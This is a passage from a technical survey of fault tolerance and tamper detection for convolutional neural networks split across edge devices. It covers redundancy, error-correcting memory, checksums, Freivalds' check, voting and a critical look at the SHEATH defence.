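If the 62% means percentage points and the networks started near 99%, the attacks cut accuracy to about 37% and the filter recovered roughly 38 of the 62 points, so about one image in four would still get a wrong label. An average over several networks and attacks also hides large differences. In the 2021 study, accuracy after an attack ranged from 1% to more than 99%, depending on the layer and the type of noise. The filter helps only if it runs on a node that the attacker does not control.

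### How far these results apply to other networks

Hasan, of Tennessee Technological University, co-wrote all four studies, and most of his co-authors worked on more than one of them. Nobody outside the group appears to have repeated the experiments on divided networks. The studies also rely heavily on LeNet and MNIST. Handwritten digits are easy to tell apart, so a network can tolerate errors that would change its answer on a harder task. Scaling the first layer by 0.6 left LeNet with 97.9% accuracy and AlexNet with 84.8%, which is consistent with this.

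Relying on simulation is less of a problem here than it is for hardware faults. An altered weight has the same effect in simulation as on a Raspberry Pi, so Mohammed and colleagues' use of real boards matters for measuring how long an attack takes but hardly affects the accuracy measured after it. The exception is tampering in the circuit, where the chip's design determines which values an attacker can reach.

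The type of network makes a larger difference. LeNet and AlexNet are plain chains, in which everything a layer receives must pass through its weights. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (*Are All Layers Created Equal?*, 2019) found that random weights in any one layer of a fully connected MNIST network reduced it to guessing, as in Mason-Williams and colleagues' tests. In ResNets, many blocks of layers could receive random weights with little loss of accuracy. The researchers suggest that the skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, carries most of the signal past the damaged layers.

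This tolerance depends on the network's size and task. Zhang and colleagues also reset single blocks to the values they had before training, a milder test than new random weights. The average ImageNet error rose from 31.74% to 32.42% in ResNet152 and from 34.74% to 38.54% in ResNet50. These averages exclude the first block of each stage, whose skip connection has its own weights. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that random weights in a single layer often reduced accuracy to chance in the smaller ResNet34, while a vision transformer and two GPT-2 language models frequently lost little.

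A divided ResNet may still be less robust than tests on single layers suggest, because a node usually holds several layers. When Zhang and colleagues took all the layers of a ResNet152 that were harmless to reset individually and reset them at once, the network performed poorly. Resetting about half of them, chosen differently, did much less damage. This robustness also applies only to altered weights. If a node holds complete blocks, the data on the skip connections also passes through that node, and its owner can change the data before sending it on.

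## Fault-tolerance methods carried over to neural networks

Engineers repeated calculations, stored check bits and compared sums to catch hardware errors long before anyone split a neural network across small devices. These methods assume that errors are accidental, and tampering often defeats them because the check runs on the same node as the calculation it is meant to verify.

### Repeating the computation

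Running a calculation twice and comparing the results reveals an error but not which result is wrong. Triple modular redundancy runs three copies and takes a majority vote, which gives the correct result as long as no more than one copy is wrong. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) write that this takes more than three times the chip area and power, and that chips that use it often don't apply it to their large memories.

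If each copy errs independently with probability p, two or more copies are wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 1%, this is about 0.03%. In a chain, the position of the vote matters too. If each of five nodes errs 1% of the time and every error carries through to the output, a single chain gives a wrong result 4.9% of the time. Three complete chains with one vote at the end reduce this to about 0.70%. Three copies of each node, with a vote after every stage, reduce it to about 0.15%, because an error in one copy is outvoted before it reaches the next stage. Both arrangements use fifteen nodes, and both figures assume that the voting itself never fails.

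Many devices don't have time for full duplication. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman) gives the example of a self-driving car that must process each camera frame within 33 milliseconds. The object detector YOLOv5 takes 25.5 milliseconds, so protection can add less than 30%, while a second run on the same chip would add 100%. The second run would also use the same corrupted weights and broken circuits, so both runs may give the same wrong answer.

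If all the copies run on one node, its owner can alter every copy, or just the vote. Redundancy therefore helps against tampering only when the copies run on nodes with different owners.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. The most common kind corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) describes it as a practical way to protect network weights from occasional errors.

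The principle is easiest to see in a word of seven bits, where positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits and the other four hold data:

- Check 1 requires an even number of ones in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 requires the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 requires the same for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6 gives the position to correct. An eighth bit makes the total number of ones even. After two flips the total is still even but some checks fail, so the memory reports an error it cannot repair.

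Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits, typically eight for every 64 bits of data. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) describes two designs that avoid the extra memory by storing the check bits inside the weights. Most trained weights are small, so their highest bits after the sign carry no information. One design uses seven of every 64 bits for checks and corrects one flipped bit, and the other uses fourteen and corrects two.

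Error-correcting memory also uses more energy and slows programs. *FT-CNN* (Zhao, Di and colleagues, 2020) cites measurements of a strong version that can survive the failure of a whole memory chip. On average it used 40% more memory energy and 20% more system energy, and it reduced the performance of calculation-heavy programs by 20%.

Ma and Bloom tested how well the usual kind protects the 8-bit weights of six small fully connected networks that predict a quantity, such as a house price, instead of a class. About a third of the simulated particle strikes flipped two or more neighbouring bits, and the rest flipped one. The table gives the median excess error that the damage caused across the six tasks, with the unprotected network set to 1.

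| Protection | Up to 1% of weight bits corrupted | Up to 100% corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Capped activations | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Error-correcting memory | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Projection Healing | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Error-correcting memory halved the excess error when damage was light, but was almost useless once several bit flips often fell in the same word. Ma and Bloom's own method, Projection Healing, trains the network so that the values in each row of weights nearly follow a combination of 32 cosine curves. At run time, the software finds values that depart sharply from this pattern and recalculates them from the undamaged ones. The training raised the error of the undamaged network by a median of 0.3%, but by 11.8% on one task.

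Error-correcting memory does not protect arithmetic. *Repair Brain Damage* (2026) tries to cover both with one code. It writes a layer's output as

y = (H + E)x + e

where H holds the correct weights, E the errors in memory and e the errors in the calculation, and it designs the code to correct both E and e.

These methods do not stop a node's owner from changing the weights, because the memory calculates matching check bits for each new weight and reports no error. *SANAI* (2026) is designed to detect bit flips by outsiders. It makes the check bits depend on a secret key, stores them in the lowest bits of the weights, and detects any single flip with certainty. Its checking circuit is 40% smaller and 2.6 times faster than a conventional circuit that also corrects errors, but it relies on software to repair the weights. The key makes it hard for an outsider to choose flips that pass the check,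 but an owner who extracts the key from the chip could do so.

### Range checks on activations

When Li and colleagues' range-based detector raises an alarm, the device must usually run the inference again. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman designed Ranger to avoid this second run by reducing abnormal values to a plausible size and continuing the inference.

Like the method of Hong and colleagues, Ranger caps each activation function at the largest output it produced in a trial run. Ranger's trial run uses about 20% of the training images. Ranger also applies the same cap to any pooling, reshaping or joining step that follows.

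The second set of caps matters because a fault can occur after the activation function. Suppose a ReLU has a cap of 10, the next ReLU has a cap of 1,000, and a fault in the pooling step between them turns a 2 into 1,026. If the convolution after the pooling step copies this value into every channel, the second ReLU reduces each copy only to 1,000. If Ranger also caps the pooling output at 10, every copy is 10 instead of the correct 2, which the network can probably tolerate.

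The tests covered six image classifiers and two networks that steer cars. Ranger reduced the average share of faults that changed a classifier's answer from 14.92% to 0.44%. For one steering network, the share of faults that shifted the steering angle by more than a threshold fell from 24.98% to 0.49%. For the other, which gives the angle in radians, it fell only from 20.42% to 7.35%. None of the eight networks lost accuracy on fault-free images. Ranger added 0.53% more arithmetic on average, and the average run time rose 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds.

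These results come from one random bit flip per run and ten images per network, all handled correctly by the undamaged network. The researchers did not inject faults into the last fully connected layer, because capping the final scores does not help. They used 32-bit and 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which allow very large errors. Ranger gave almost no benefit in the 8-bit networks that Ma and Bloom tested, and capping did not help against Abumandour and colleagues' attack.

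A receiving node can check the range of incoming data, so the check does not have to run on the suspect node. But a tampered node can do serious harm with values that pass the check, such as the zeros in the *FeSHI* attack, which are within the normal range of every ReLU.

### Checksums for matrix products and convolutions

Algorithm-based fault tolerance checks a matrix multiplication using the row and column sums of the product, which can be calculated without computing the product. Let A be [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B be [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. Their product C is [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

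- The column sums of A are 4 and 6. Multiplying them by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, which must equal the column sums of C.
- The row sums of B are 11 and 15. Multiplying A by them gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, which must equal the row sums of C.

If a fault changes 43 to 59, the first column of C adds up to 78 instead of 62, and the second row adds up to 109 instead of 93. The entry in the second row and first column is therefore 16 too high, so the device subtracts 16 and recovers 43.

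Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, and the two checks add 2n². That is 2% more for n = 100 and 100% more for the 2 × 2 example. CNNs often involve small or irregular matrices. When Zhao, Di and colleagues added ordinary matrix checksums to four CNNs, run time rose by 27.9% for AlexNet, 45.8% for VGG-19, 57.5% for YOLOv2 and 61.2% for ResNet-18.

FT-CNN applies the idea to the convolution as a whole. Convolving an input with the sum of two filters gives the same result as convolving it with each filter and adding the outputs, and the same holds for a sum of images. FT-CNN therefore sums all the images in a batch, sums all the filters in the layer, convolves the two sums once, and compares the result with the sum of all the outputs.

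A second checksum, which weights filter j by j, finds the faulty filter. If the plain sum is off by 16 and the weighted sum by 48, the fault is in filter 3, because 48 / 16 = 3. FT-CNN runs the plain check, which takes little computation, on every convolution and tries to locate and correct an error only if that check fails. The protection lengthened run time by at most 8% on all four networks, and by less than 9% with injected errors.

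This was measured on a supercomputer with batches of 64 images. An edge device may process one image at a time, in which case the check adds proportionally more computation. Node 2 of the LeNet-5 chain has 16 filters, so one extra convolution adds about 6% to its multiplications for a single image, but would add only 0.1% for a batch of 64.

FT-CNN is designed for at most one fault per convolution, although that fault may corrupt many output values. It can also detect multiple faults, but the device then has to recompute the layer. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding makes the two checksums differ slightly, so the check needs a tolerance, and errors smaller than the tolerance go undetected. The checksums also don't work across a ReLU, because the sum of its outputs generally differs from the ReLU of the summed inputs. For example, ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3, but ReLU(3 − 2) is 1. Activation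 functions therefore need a different kind of protection, such as Ranger's caps.

### Checksums from a tampered node

The same example shows why checksums from a tampered node can't be trusted. Let the rows of A be the data for two images and B the node's weights. If the owner changes the weight 8 to 9, the node computes [[19, 24], [43, 54]]. It also computes the checksums from the altered weights, so the column sums (62 and 78) and row sums (43 and 97) all match the false output.

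A trusted node that holds the row sums of the correct weights, 11 and 15, can detect the tampering. It multiplies the input by these sums and gets 41 and 93, which don't match the output's row sums of 43 and 97. But an attacker who knows how the check works can make the tampered node send the incorrect output [[20, 21], [43, 50]] instead. Its rows add up to 41 and 93, so the check passes.

Freivalds' check closes this gap by replacing the plain sum with one that uses secret random weights. The trusted node picks a random vector r and compares C × r with A × (B × r). If r is (2, 5), then B × r is (40, 54), and A × (40, 54) is (148, 336). The correct output gives the same two numbers. The forged output gives 2 × 20 + 5 × 21 = 145 for the first row, so the trusted node rejects it.

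The forgery raised one value by 1 and lowered its neighbour by 1, so it passes only if the two entries of r are equal. In general, an error in a row passes only if one entry of r has the one value that cancels the others. If the calculation uses whole numbers modulo a prime p and r is random, the chance of this is at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a prime near two billion. *Maverick* (2026) states the same bound and notes that the check always accepts a correct result.

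It also points out that the method saves no computation when a node multiplies one matrix by one vector, as it does for a single image, because calculating B × r takes as long as the node's own work. However, the trusted node can calculate B × r once, in advance, and reuse it for every image. Node 4 of the LeNet-5 chain does 48,000 multiplications per image, and checking them with the prepared vector takes 520 (400 for the input and 120 for the output), which is 92 times fewer. Node 2 does 240,000, and checking them takes 2,776. The vector must stay secret, because a node that knows it can construct an error that cancels out in the check.

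*Slalom* (2018) uses this check inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or change. The protected part sends the convolutional and fully connected layers to a faster, untrusted device, checks each result and computes the remaining steps. Slalom first converts the inputs and weights to integers so that the comparison is exact.

In a chain of edge devices, the verifier needs the suspect node's input, its output before the ReLU and a vector prepared from the true weights. This protects against a node that misreports its own calculation. It does not detect false input, so each untrusted node needs a check, and the output a node sends to the verifier must match what the next node received. Alternatively, a neighbouring node can recompute part of the work.

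### Proofs and trusted hardware since 2025

*Sable* (2026) lists four kinds of evidence that an inference ran correctly: trusted hardware, repetition by others, statistical fingerprints and cryptographic proofs. Only a proof lets anyone check the result later without the weights, relying only on cryptography.

Such proofs still require a lot of computation for small devices. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) tests a four-layer fully connected network for MNIST with about 10,000 parameters. The proof took about 230 milliseconds to generate and 154 to verify. Running the network takes only about 10,000 multiplications per image, which a modern processor finishes in far less than 154 milliseconds. At this size, a verifier that holds the weights would save time by recomputing the whole network.

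Trusted hardware adds much less overhead. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes a system that attaches to each result evidence that the intended network ran on real sensor data. This added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to inference, which implies an inference time of a little over one second. The evidence is only as reliable as the chip's isolation of the protected program from the node's owner.

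In *TensorCommitments* (2026), the client spot-checks the provider's intermediate results. The provider publishes a short digital fingerprint of these results before it knows which ones the client will check, so it cannot adjust them afterwards. One use the paper lists is requests that pass through several providers in turn, and a chain of devices that each run some of a CNN's layers has the same structure.

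A check that tolerates small differences is less reliable than an exact one. *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026) uses a neural processing unit, a chip for neural network arithmetic, to recompute embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. In the tests, exact comparison worked when the reference came from the same device and settings. A tolerance wide enough to accept the chip's normal deviation from floating-point results also let an attacker succeed on nearly every query. The exact check slowed a language model on the same device by 1.3%, compared with 23–31% when the main processor did the checking.

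### Networks that keep working when nodes drop out

When a node drops out of a plain layer-wise chain, the system can only guess the answer. *Guardians of the Deep Fog* (Yousefpour, Devic and colleagues, 2019) introduced deepFogGuard, which adds connections that skip a node, so each node sends its output to the next two nodes. A node adds the two arrays it receives, padding the smaller one with zeros, and if one is missing, it continues with the other. The network is trained with these connections in place, so it needs no retraining when a node fails.

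*ResiliNet* (Yousefpour, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) added a training method called failout, which randomly switches off whole nodes so that the remaining layers learn to use the skip connections. ResiliNet uses these connections only when a node has failed, which saves bandwidth. The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 for MobileNet divided among three nodes, the last of which is a cloud server that never fails.

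| Failed node | Unprotected | deepFogGuard | ResiliNet | ResiliNet, skip connections always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.64 | 87.54 | 87.75 | 88.11 |
| first | 10.27 | 69.42 | 75.55 | 78.98 |
| second | 9.85 | 62.76 | 59.18 | 75.65 |
| both | 10.07 | 10.02 | 10.11 | 9.71 |

Each skip connection passes over only one node, so the failure of two adjacent nodes cuts every path. ResiliNet showed the same pattern in a four-node fully connected network that recognises physical activities from body sensors. It kept 91.12% accuracy when nodes 1 and 3 failed, but fell to 8.12%, the level of guessing, when nodes 1 and 2 failed.

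ResiliNet's average benefit is smaller than its benefit when nodes fail, because failures are rare. If the first MobileNet node fails 4% of the time and the second 2%, both work 94.08% of the time. Weighting each row of the table by its probability gives an average accuracy of 82.1% for the unprotected network and 86.66% for ResiliNet.

In *Model and system robustness in distributed CNN inference at the edge*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reject layer-wise partitioning because one failure removes whole layers. Their method, RobustDiCE, splits every layer by filters and requires no retraining. It scores each filter's importance from the size of its weights, how sensitive the output is to them, and how much the output changes when the filter is missing. It then groups filters of similar importance, copies some so that each group divides evenly, and distributes each group among the devices.

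The researchers ran AlexNet on four small NVIDIA boards and compared RobustDiCE with a split that ignores importance.

| Boards lost | RobustDiCE | Split that ignores importance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.55% | 56.55% |
| 1 | 52.40% | 41.07% |
| 2 | 45.28% | 23.50% |
| 3 | 28.93% | 6.42% |

A full copy of AlexNet on every board would keep 56.55% accuracy until the last board failed, but it takes about 150 MB of memory per board. RobustDiCE needs less than half of that. Boards detect failures by a timeout. If the timeout is too short, they discard results from boards that are working but slow. However, a timeout of 30 milliseconds raised the time per image in VGG16 to as much as 171.72 milliseconds.

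Codes can replace full copies of the work. *CoCoI* (2025) splits and encodes a layer's work so that the results from a subset of devices, for example any two of three, are enough to recover the layer's output. In a simple code of this kind, device 1 convolves one part of the input to get y₁, device 2 convolves another part of the same size to get y₂, and device 3 convolves the sum of the two parts. Since convolution preserves sums, device 3 gets y₁ + y₂ (leaving out the biases). If device 2 fails, subtracting y₁ from device 3's result gives y₂.

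None of these systems is designed for nodes that send false data. Yousefpour and colleagues state that ResiliNet covers only crashes. A tampered node still signals that it is running, so the next node uses its data and leaves the skip connection off. In deepFogGuard, the next node adds the false values to the correct ones. The coded example does reveal a false result if all three devices respond, because the third result no longer equals the sum of the other two, but it does not show which device sent it.

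### Voting among nodes that may lie

Wallis, Reich and colleagues (2021), in *QUDOS*, propose copying each layer of a divided network to n nodes and accepting a result only if more than t × n of them send it, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. With three copies and t = ½, at least two nodes must agree, so a single corrupted node cannot get a wrong result accepted.

An attacker who controls more nodes may gain a majority at some layer, and a majority at one layer is enough to falsify the answer. The researchers simulated this with 75 nodes, corrupting some at random.

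| Corrupted nodes | 15 layers, 5 copies each | 5 layers, 15 copies each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 22% | below 1% |
| 25 | above 99% | below 32% |

*Chance that the attack succeeds.*

More copies of fewer layers are therefore safer than fewer copies of more layers. A layer-wise chain could get closer to the second arrangement by giving each node several layers, if the nodes have enough memory. Requiring more copies to agree makes a result harder to falsify but easier to block. If all copies must agree, one node that returns a false result can stop the chain.

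The number of copies depends on how nodes fail. Let f be the number of faulty nodes the system must tolerate at one stage.

| Type of failure | Copies needed | For f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes crash | f + 1 | 2 |
| Nodes lie, and the receiver only has to notice | f + 1 | 2 |
| Nodes lie, and the receiver must find the correct result | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Nodes lie, and the copies must first agree on an input whose sender may also lie | 3f + 1 | 4 |

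If devices can only crash, one surviving copy is enough, but if they can return false results, the correct copies must outnumber the false ones. The last row applies when a sender can give each copy a different input and messages carry no digital signatures. Codes follow the same pattern. If any k results are enough to recover the answer, a code needs k + f devices to survive f crashes and k + 2f to correct f false results. With k = 2, surviving one crash takes three devices and correcting one false result takes four.

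These numbers hold only if the copies fail independently. If three nodes have the same owner, that owner controls all three votes. Copies that load their weights from the same altered file will agree on the same false result, and copies that share a design flaw or power supply can fail together. Two copies with accidental errors will rarely send identical numbers, so they usually fail to win the vote, but two colluding nodes can agree on a false number and win.

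Honest copies must also produce identical results, or the vote can fail even without an attack. *Sable* notes that floating-point results change with the software routine, the number of inputs in a batch and the order of additions. Using identical devices with identical settings avoids this problem but makes a shared fault more likely. Integer arithmetic with fixed rounding rules would let different devices take part in the same vote.

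Wallis and colleagues assume that all nodes are equally trustworthy and that the attacker knows nothing about the network. They simulated the votes but did not measure accuracy, run time or traffic on real devices. For LeNet-5, running three copies of each of the five nodes would require fifteen devices. Each device would need the previous stage's output from all three copies in order to vote, which would raise the traffic between nodes 2 and 3 from 1,600 values per image to 14,400.

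## Rechecking an untrusted node, and two untrusted nodes in a row

Voting takes at least three copies of every node, which few groups of small devices can spare. The SHEATH defence needs only a trusted node after each untrusted one. The trusted node recomputes a small part of the previous node's work and compares the results. If they differ, it rebuilds the previous node's feature map and continues with that. Asif and colleagues published a first version of SHEATH in 2024 and the final version in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2025.

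### Noise in one layer and in two

Asif and colleagues built a small digit classifier called EdgeCNN to see how much damage one node can do. It has two convolutional layers of 32 filters each, a max-pooling layer, a third convolutional layer of 64 filters and two fully connected layers. Each layer runs on its own node. Without tampering, EdgeCNN labels 98.87% of MNIST test images correctly.

They added noise to a random share of the values in a feature map. An affected value x becomes

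x′ = x + n

where n is a random number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s × σ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the untampered feature map, and s is the noise strength. They also tested a "polarity switch", which reverses the sign of a random share of the values. Mohammed and colleagues had reversed the signs of weights instead.

| Alteration | Share of values altered | Accuracy without SHEATH | Accuracy with SHEATH |
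|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, strength 10% | 65% | 85.49% | 97.55% |
| Noise, strength 50% | 65% | 18.43% | 97.55% |
| Noise, strength 90% | 65% | 12.51% | 97.55% |
| Signs reversed | 75% | 10.39% | 97.36% |
| Signs reversed | 85% | 6.26% | 97.36% |
| Signs reversed | 95% | 4.23% | 97.36% |

By the formula, noise of strength 50% on 65% of the values is about 54% as large as the feature map. Arora and colleagues found that later layers shrink noise, but they used noise of only 10%. Most of the damage seems to come from the random spread of the noise. The average shift is the same in the first three rows, yet accuracy falls by 67 percentage points when the strength rises from 10% to 50%. A shift that many activations share can largely cancel in the next layer if that layer's weights have mixed signs, as in Kolesnikov and Semenova's calculation.

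It is unclear whether these accuracies describe one attacked layer or two. In one passage, Asif and colleagues use the table to show that SHEATH protects the first and third convolutions when both receive noise. In the next, they use it to show that the trusted node computes five feature maps and rebuilds the other 59. Those 64 maps fit only the third convolution, because the first has 32 filters. The 18.43% could therefore come from tampering with one node or two.

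They did test noise in the third convolution alone and in the first and third together, but they present those results as graphs, with no numbers in the text. They write that noise from the first convolution carries forward and lowers accuracy further when the third is noisy too, but they do not state by how many points. The effect is plausible, since the additive bound also allows errors from several layers to accumulate.

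### Is the noise hidden?

Asif and colleagues describe the attack as stealthy because it changes the mean and standard deviation of the feature map only slightly. Their own measurements for EdgeCNN, at noise strength 50%, show a large change in the mean:

| Share of values altered | Mean | Mean predicted by the formula | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8668 | 0.8668 | 1.4198 |
| 5% | 0.9109 | 0.9101 | 1.4284 |
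| 25% | 1.0764 | 1.0835 | 1.4746 |
| 50% | 1.2954 | 1.3002 | 1.4902 |

The mean rises by half because the noise has mean μ and is added to half of the values. The mean also rises by about half in LeNet-5, from 1.07 to 1.61 on MNIST and from 1.11 to 1.66 on Fashion-MNIST. In EdgeCNN, the standard deviation rises by only 5%. The formula predicts a larger rise, to about 1.57, and the paper does not explain the difference.

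A 49% rise in the mean would be easy to notice over a batch of images. Whether it would be noticeable for a single image depends on how much the mean normally varies between images, which Asif and colleagues do not report. Altering 5% of the values raises the mean by only 5%, which could easily go unnoticed, but the text gives no accuracy for that case. The measurements of the mean stop at 50% of values altered and the accuracy table starts at 65%, so the text has no example of noise that is both hard to notice and harmful to accuracy.

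The threat model also includes a subtler attacker, who changes a node's parameters while keeping their mean and variance the same. Neither alteration in the accuracy table preserves both the mean and variance of the feature map. Reversing 95% of the signs would turn a mean of 0.87 into about −0.78. If the node normally applies a ReLU before sending its output, a single negative value reveals the tampering.

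Asif and colleagues argue that noise is harder to detect in deeper layers, where feature maps contain more zeros. But Patel and colleagues found that the many zeros left by ReLU make many existing attacks more obvious. The two papers share two authors, Hasan and Rahman. For this kind of noise, Patel and colleagues' view is more convincing, because random noise turns almost every zero it touches into another number. If 60% of a feature map is normally zero and noise reaches 65% of its values, only about 21% of the values remain zero.

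### Recomputing a few filters

SHEATH has a checking step and a recovery step. For the check, the trusted node holds exact copies of a few of the untrusted node's filters, a set that Asif and colleagues call PseudoNet. It applies them to the same input that the untrusted node received and compares the results with the corresponding channels of the feature map that arrived. The measure is the mean squared error:

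MSE = (1/k) × Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

The pᵢ are the trusted node's values, the cᵢ are the values it received and k is the number of values compared. If it computes 2, 0 and 1 but receives 2, 0 and 1.3, the MSE is 0.09/3 = 0.03. The alarm threshold is zero, so any difference triggers recovery. If the values match, the trusted node uses the received feature map unchanged.

Asif and colleagues choose the number of filters by adding them one at a time, looking for the best compromise between detection accuracy and computing time. In EdgeCNN, they settled on five of the 64 filters in the third convolution.

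The trusted node needs the untrusted node's input as well as its output. In the five-node LeNet-5 chain, node 3 could check node 2 only if node 1 also sent its 1,176 values to node 3, which already receives 1,600 from node 2. SHEATH's timings leave out this traffic, because Asif and colleagues simulated the whole chain on one computer. The extra connection would also need protection, which Mehrafrooz and colleagues found can multiply a small device's computing time and energy use.

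### Missed detections

With only one recomputed filter, SHEATH missed 150 cases of noise in EdgeCNN, 42 in LeNet and 370 in MiniVGGNet, a small network for CIFAR-10 photographs. It raised no false alarms. More filters improved detection:

| Network | 1 filter | 3 filters | 5 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.62% | 99.98% | 100% |
| EdgeCNN | 95.13% | 98.91% | 99.87% |
| MiniVGGNet | 89.83% | 98.45% | 99.89% |

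*Share of correct verdicts.*

These percentages include correct verdicts on untampered feature maps, so they make missed tampering look rarer than it is. The paper does not give the number of noisy cases, but its ROC scores, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, allow an estimate. If Asif and colleagues calculated the scores from yes-or-no verdicts, a checker without false alarms scores 1 minus half the share of noisy cases it misses. SHEATH would then have missed 15% of the noisy cases for EdgeCNN, which scored 0.925, and 4.2% for LeNet, which scored 0.979. Both results fit a test with exactly 1,000 noisy cases.

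With one filter, the check was right 95.34% of the time on photographs of German traffic signs. Its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was 87.98%. If there were no false alarms here either, it missed about 21% of the noisy cases. The same calculation for LeNet on MNIST gives a miss rate of 13.7%, not 4.2%, so the paper's measures do not fully agree.

Even an exact comparison misses some noise because the trusted node checks only the channels that it recomputes. Suppose a channel has 100 values and noise alters 1% of all values at random. The probability that the noise misses this channel completely is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the noise alters 5% of the values, the probability is 0.6%. The tests show the same trend. In EdgeCNN, at a noise strength of 10%, correct verdicts rose from 96.60% to 99.98% when the share of altered values increased from 1% to 5%. With reversed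 signs, they rose from 94.52% to 99.48%.

Noise on 65% of the values would almost always affect every channel. The missed cases must therefore involve much weaker tampering than the accuracy table describes, and the text does not show how much such tampering lowers accuracy.

Checking a few filters works less well against errors confined to one filter. A corrupted stored weight in a convolution damages only one output channel, so checking five of 64 filters has only a 5/64 (8%) chance of including the damaged one. If the trusted node always checks the same five, it will never find the error in the other 92% of cases. If it picks five at random for each image, it will find the error after about 13 images on average, but it would need to store all 64 filters. SHEATH's recovery step would also need to change, because Asif and colleagues trained it on a fixed set of filters.

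Freivalds' check covers every channel and can take less computation than recomputing a single filter. In the LeNet-5 chain, recomputing one of node 2's 16 filters takes 15,000 multiplications, more than five times as many as Freivalds' check needs for the whole node. SHEATH's advantage is that it can work with the feature map the node normally sends, after the ReLU.

### The threshold of zero

Asif and colleagues chose a threshold of zero because a test without noise gave an MSE of exactly zero. Both sides of the comparison ran in the same simulation, so the test left out the rounding differences between devices, which can also make a vote fail. In the 2024 version, they noted that some variation is expected in practice. The journal version lists floating-point precision as a limitation and suggests a threshold that adapts to the data.

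The lack of false alarms in the tests is therefore weak evidence about real devices. With a threshold of zero, rounding differences could trigger recovery on every image. A higher threshold would avoid this but miss small changes. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* reports that noisy and manipulated feature maps overlap, so there may be no threshold that cleanly separates the two when noise affects the data. Integer arithmetic would remove the rounding problem here, as it would for voting.

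### Rebuilding the feature map

After an alarm, the trusted node discards the received feature map. It keeps the five channels it computed itself and uses a small CNN, trained in advance, to predict the other 59 from them. Accuracy after recovery is 97.55% at every noise strength because recovery does not use the noisy values. The type of tampering should not matter either, but accuracy after sign reversal is 97.36%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

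Accuracy after recovery is 1.32 percentage points lower than in the untampered network, or about 245 errors instead of 113 on the 10,000 MNIST test images. Asif and colleagues also tested recovery in larger networks, using a recovery CNN with two convolutional layers. Increasing the first layer from 32 to 96 filters reduced the accuracy loss from 6.03 to 0.69 percentage points in VGG10, but only from 2.52 to 1.97 points in MiniVGGNet.

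### When SHEATH is faster than duplication

The simplest alternative is for the trusted node to recompute the whole layer for every image. Asif and colleagues measured 0.2033 seconds for the check, 0.4632 seconds for recovery and 0.2784 seconds for full duplication. If recovery runs on a share p of inferences, the average time for SHEATH is

0.2033 + 0.4632p

This is less than 0.2784 only if p is below 0.0751/0.4632, or about 16%.

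| Share of inferences with recovery | SHEATH | Full duplication |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.203 s | 0.278 s |
| 5% | 0.226 s | 0.278 s |
| 16% | 0.277 s | 0.278 s |
| 50% | 0.435 s | 0.278 s |
| 100% | 0.667 s | 0.278 s |

The 16% includes false alarms as well as real tampering. Asif and colleagues call the worst case slightly slower than duplication, but it takes 2.4 times as long. They recommend duplication when attacks are frequent, as they would be if a tampered node altered every image.

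These timings make the recovery step hard to justify. After an alarm, the trusted node could recompute the whole layer in 0.2784 seconds, which is faster than recovery and restores the exact feature map. The check and recomputation together would take 0.4817 seconds, but recomputing only after alarms would be faster on average than constant duplication as long as alarms occurred on fewer than 27% of images.

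The recovery CNN may not be much smaller than the layer it replaces, although recovery could still be useful if it were. A recovery CNN that turns five channels into 32 and then into 59 has 5 × 32 + 32 × 59 = 2,048 pairs of input and output channels. The third convolution of EdgeCNN also has 32 × 64 = 2,048 pairs, so with filters of the same size, the two need the same number of weights. With 96 filters in its first layer, the recovery CNN would need three times as many. SHEATH's remaining advantage is that the trusted node does not have to hold the layer's true weights, apart from the few filters it checks.

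The 16% break-even recovery rate is uncertain because the timings are inconsistent. Recomputing five of 64 filters should take about 8% as long as recomputing all of them, but the check took 73% as long as duplication. If its time were proportional to the number of filters, SHEATH would beat duplication up to a recovery rate of about 55%. In a separate test, the check added only 1.87 milliseconds to EdgeCNN's run time, less than a hundredth of the 203.3 milliseconds it took in the comparison with duplication. It added 1.7 milliseconds to LeNet's run time and 153 milliseconds, or 3%, to MiniVGGNet's. Recovery in the larger networks took 6 to 15 milliseconds, but 463 milliseconds in the comparison with duplication.

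The hardware is also unclear. The journal version describes a laptop processor without a GPU, while the 2024 version gives identical times but mentions help from a GPU in Google's cloud. Neither is a small edge device, where the ratio between the three times could be different.

### Two untrusted nodes in a row

SHEATH depends on the trusted node having the correct input. Suppose nodes 1 and 4 of a chain are trusted, and nodes 2 and 3 are not. Node 2 should send the number 3, and node 3 should double it. Node 4 checks node 3 by doubling whatever node 2 sent, so the check passes if node 2 sends the wrong number and node 3 doubles it correctly.

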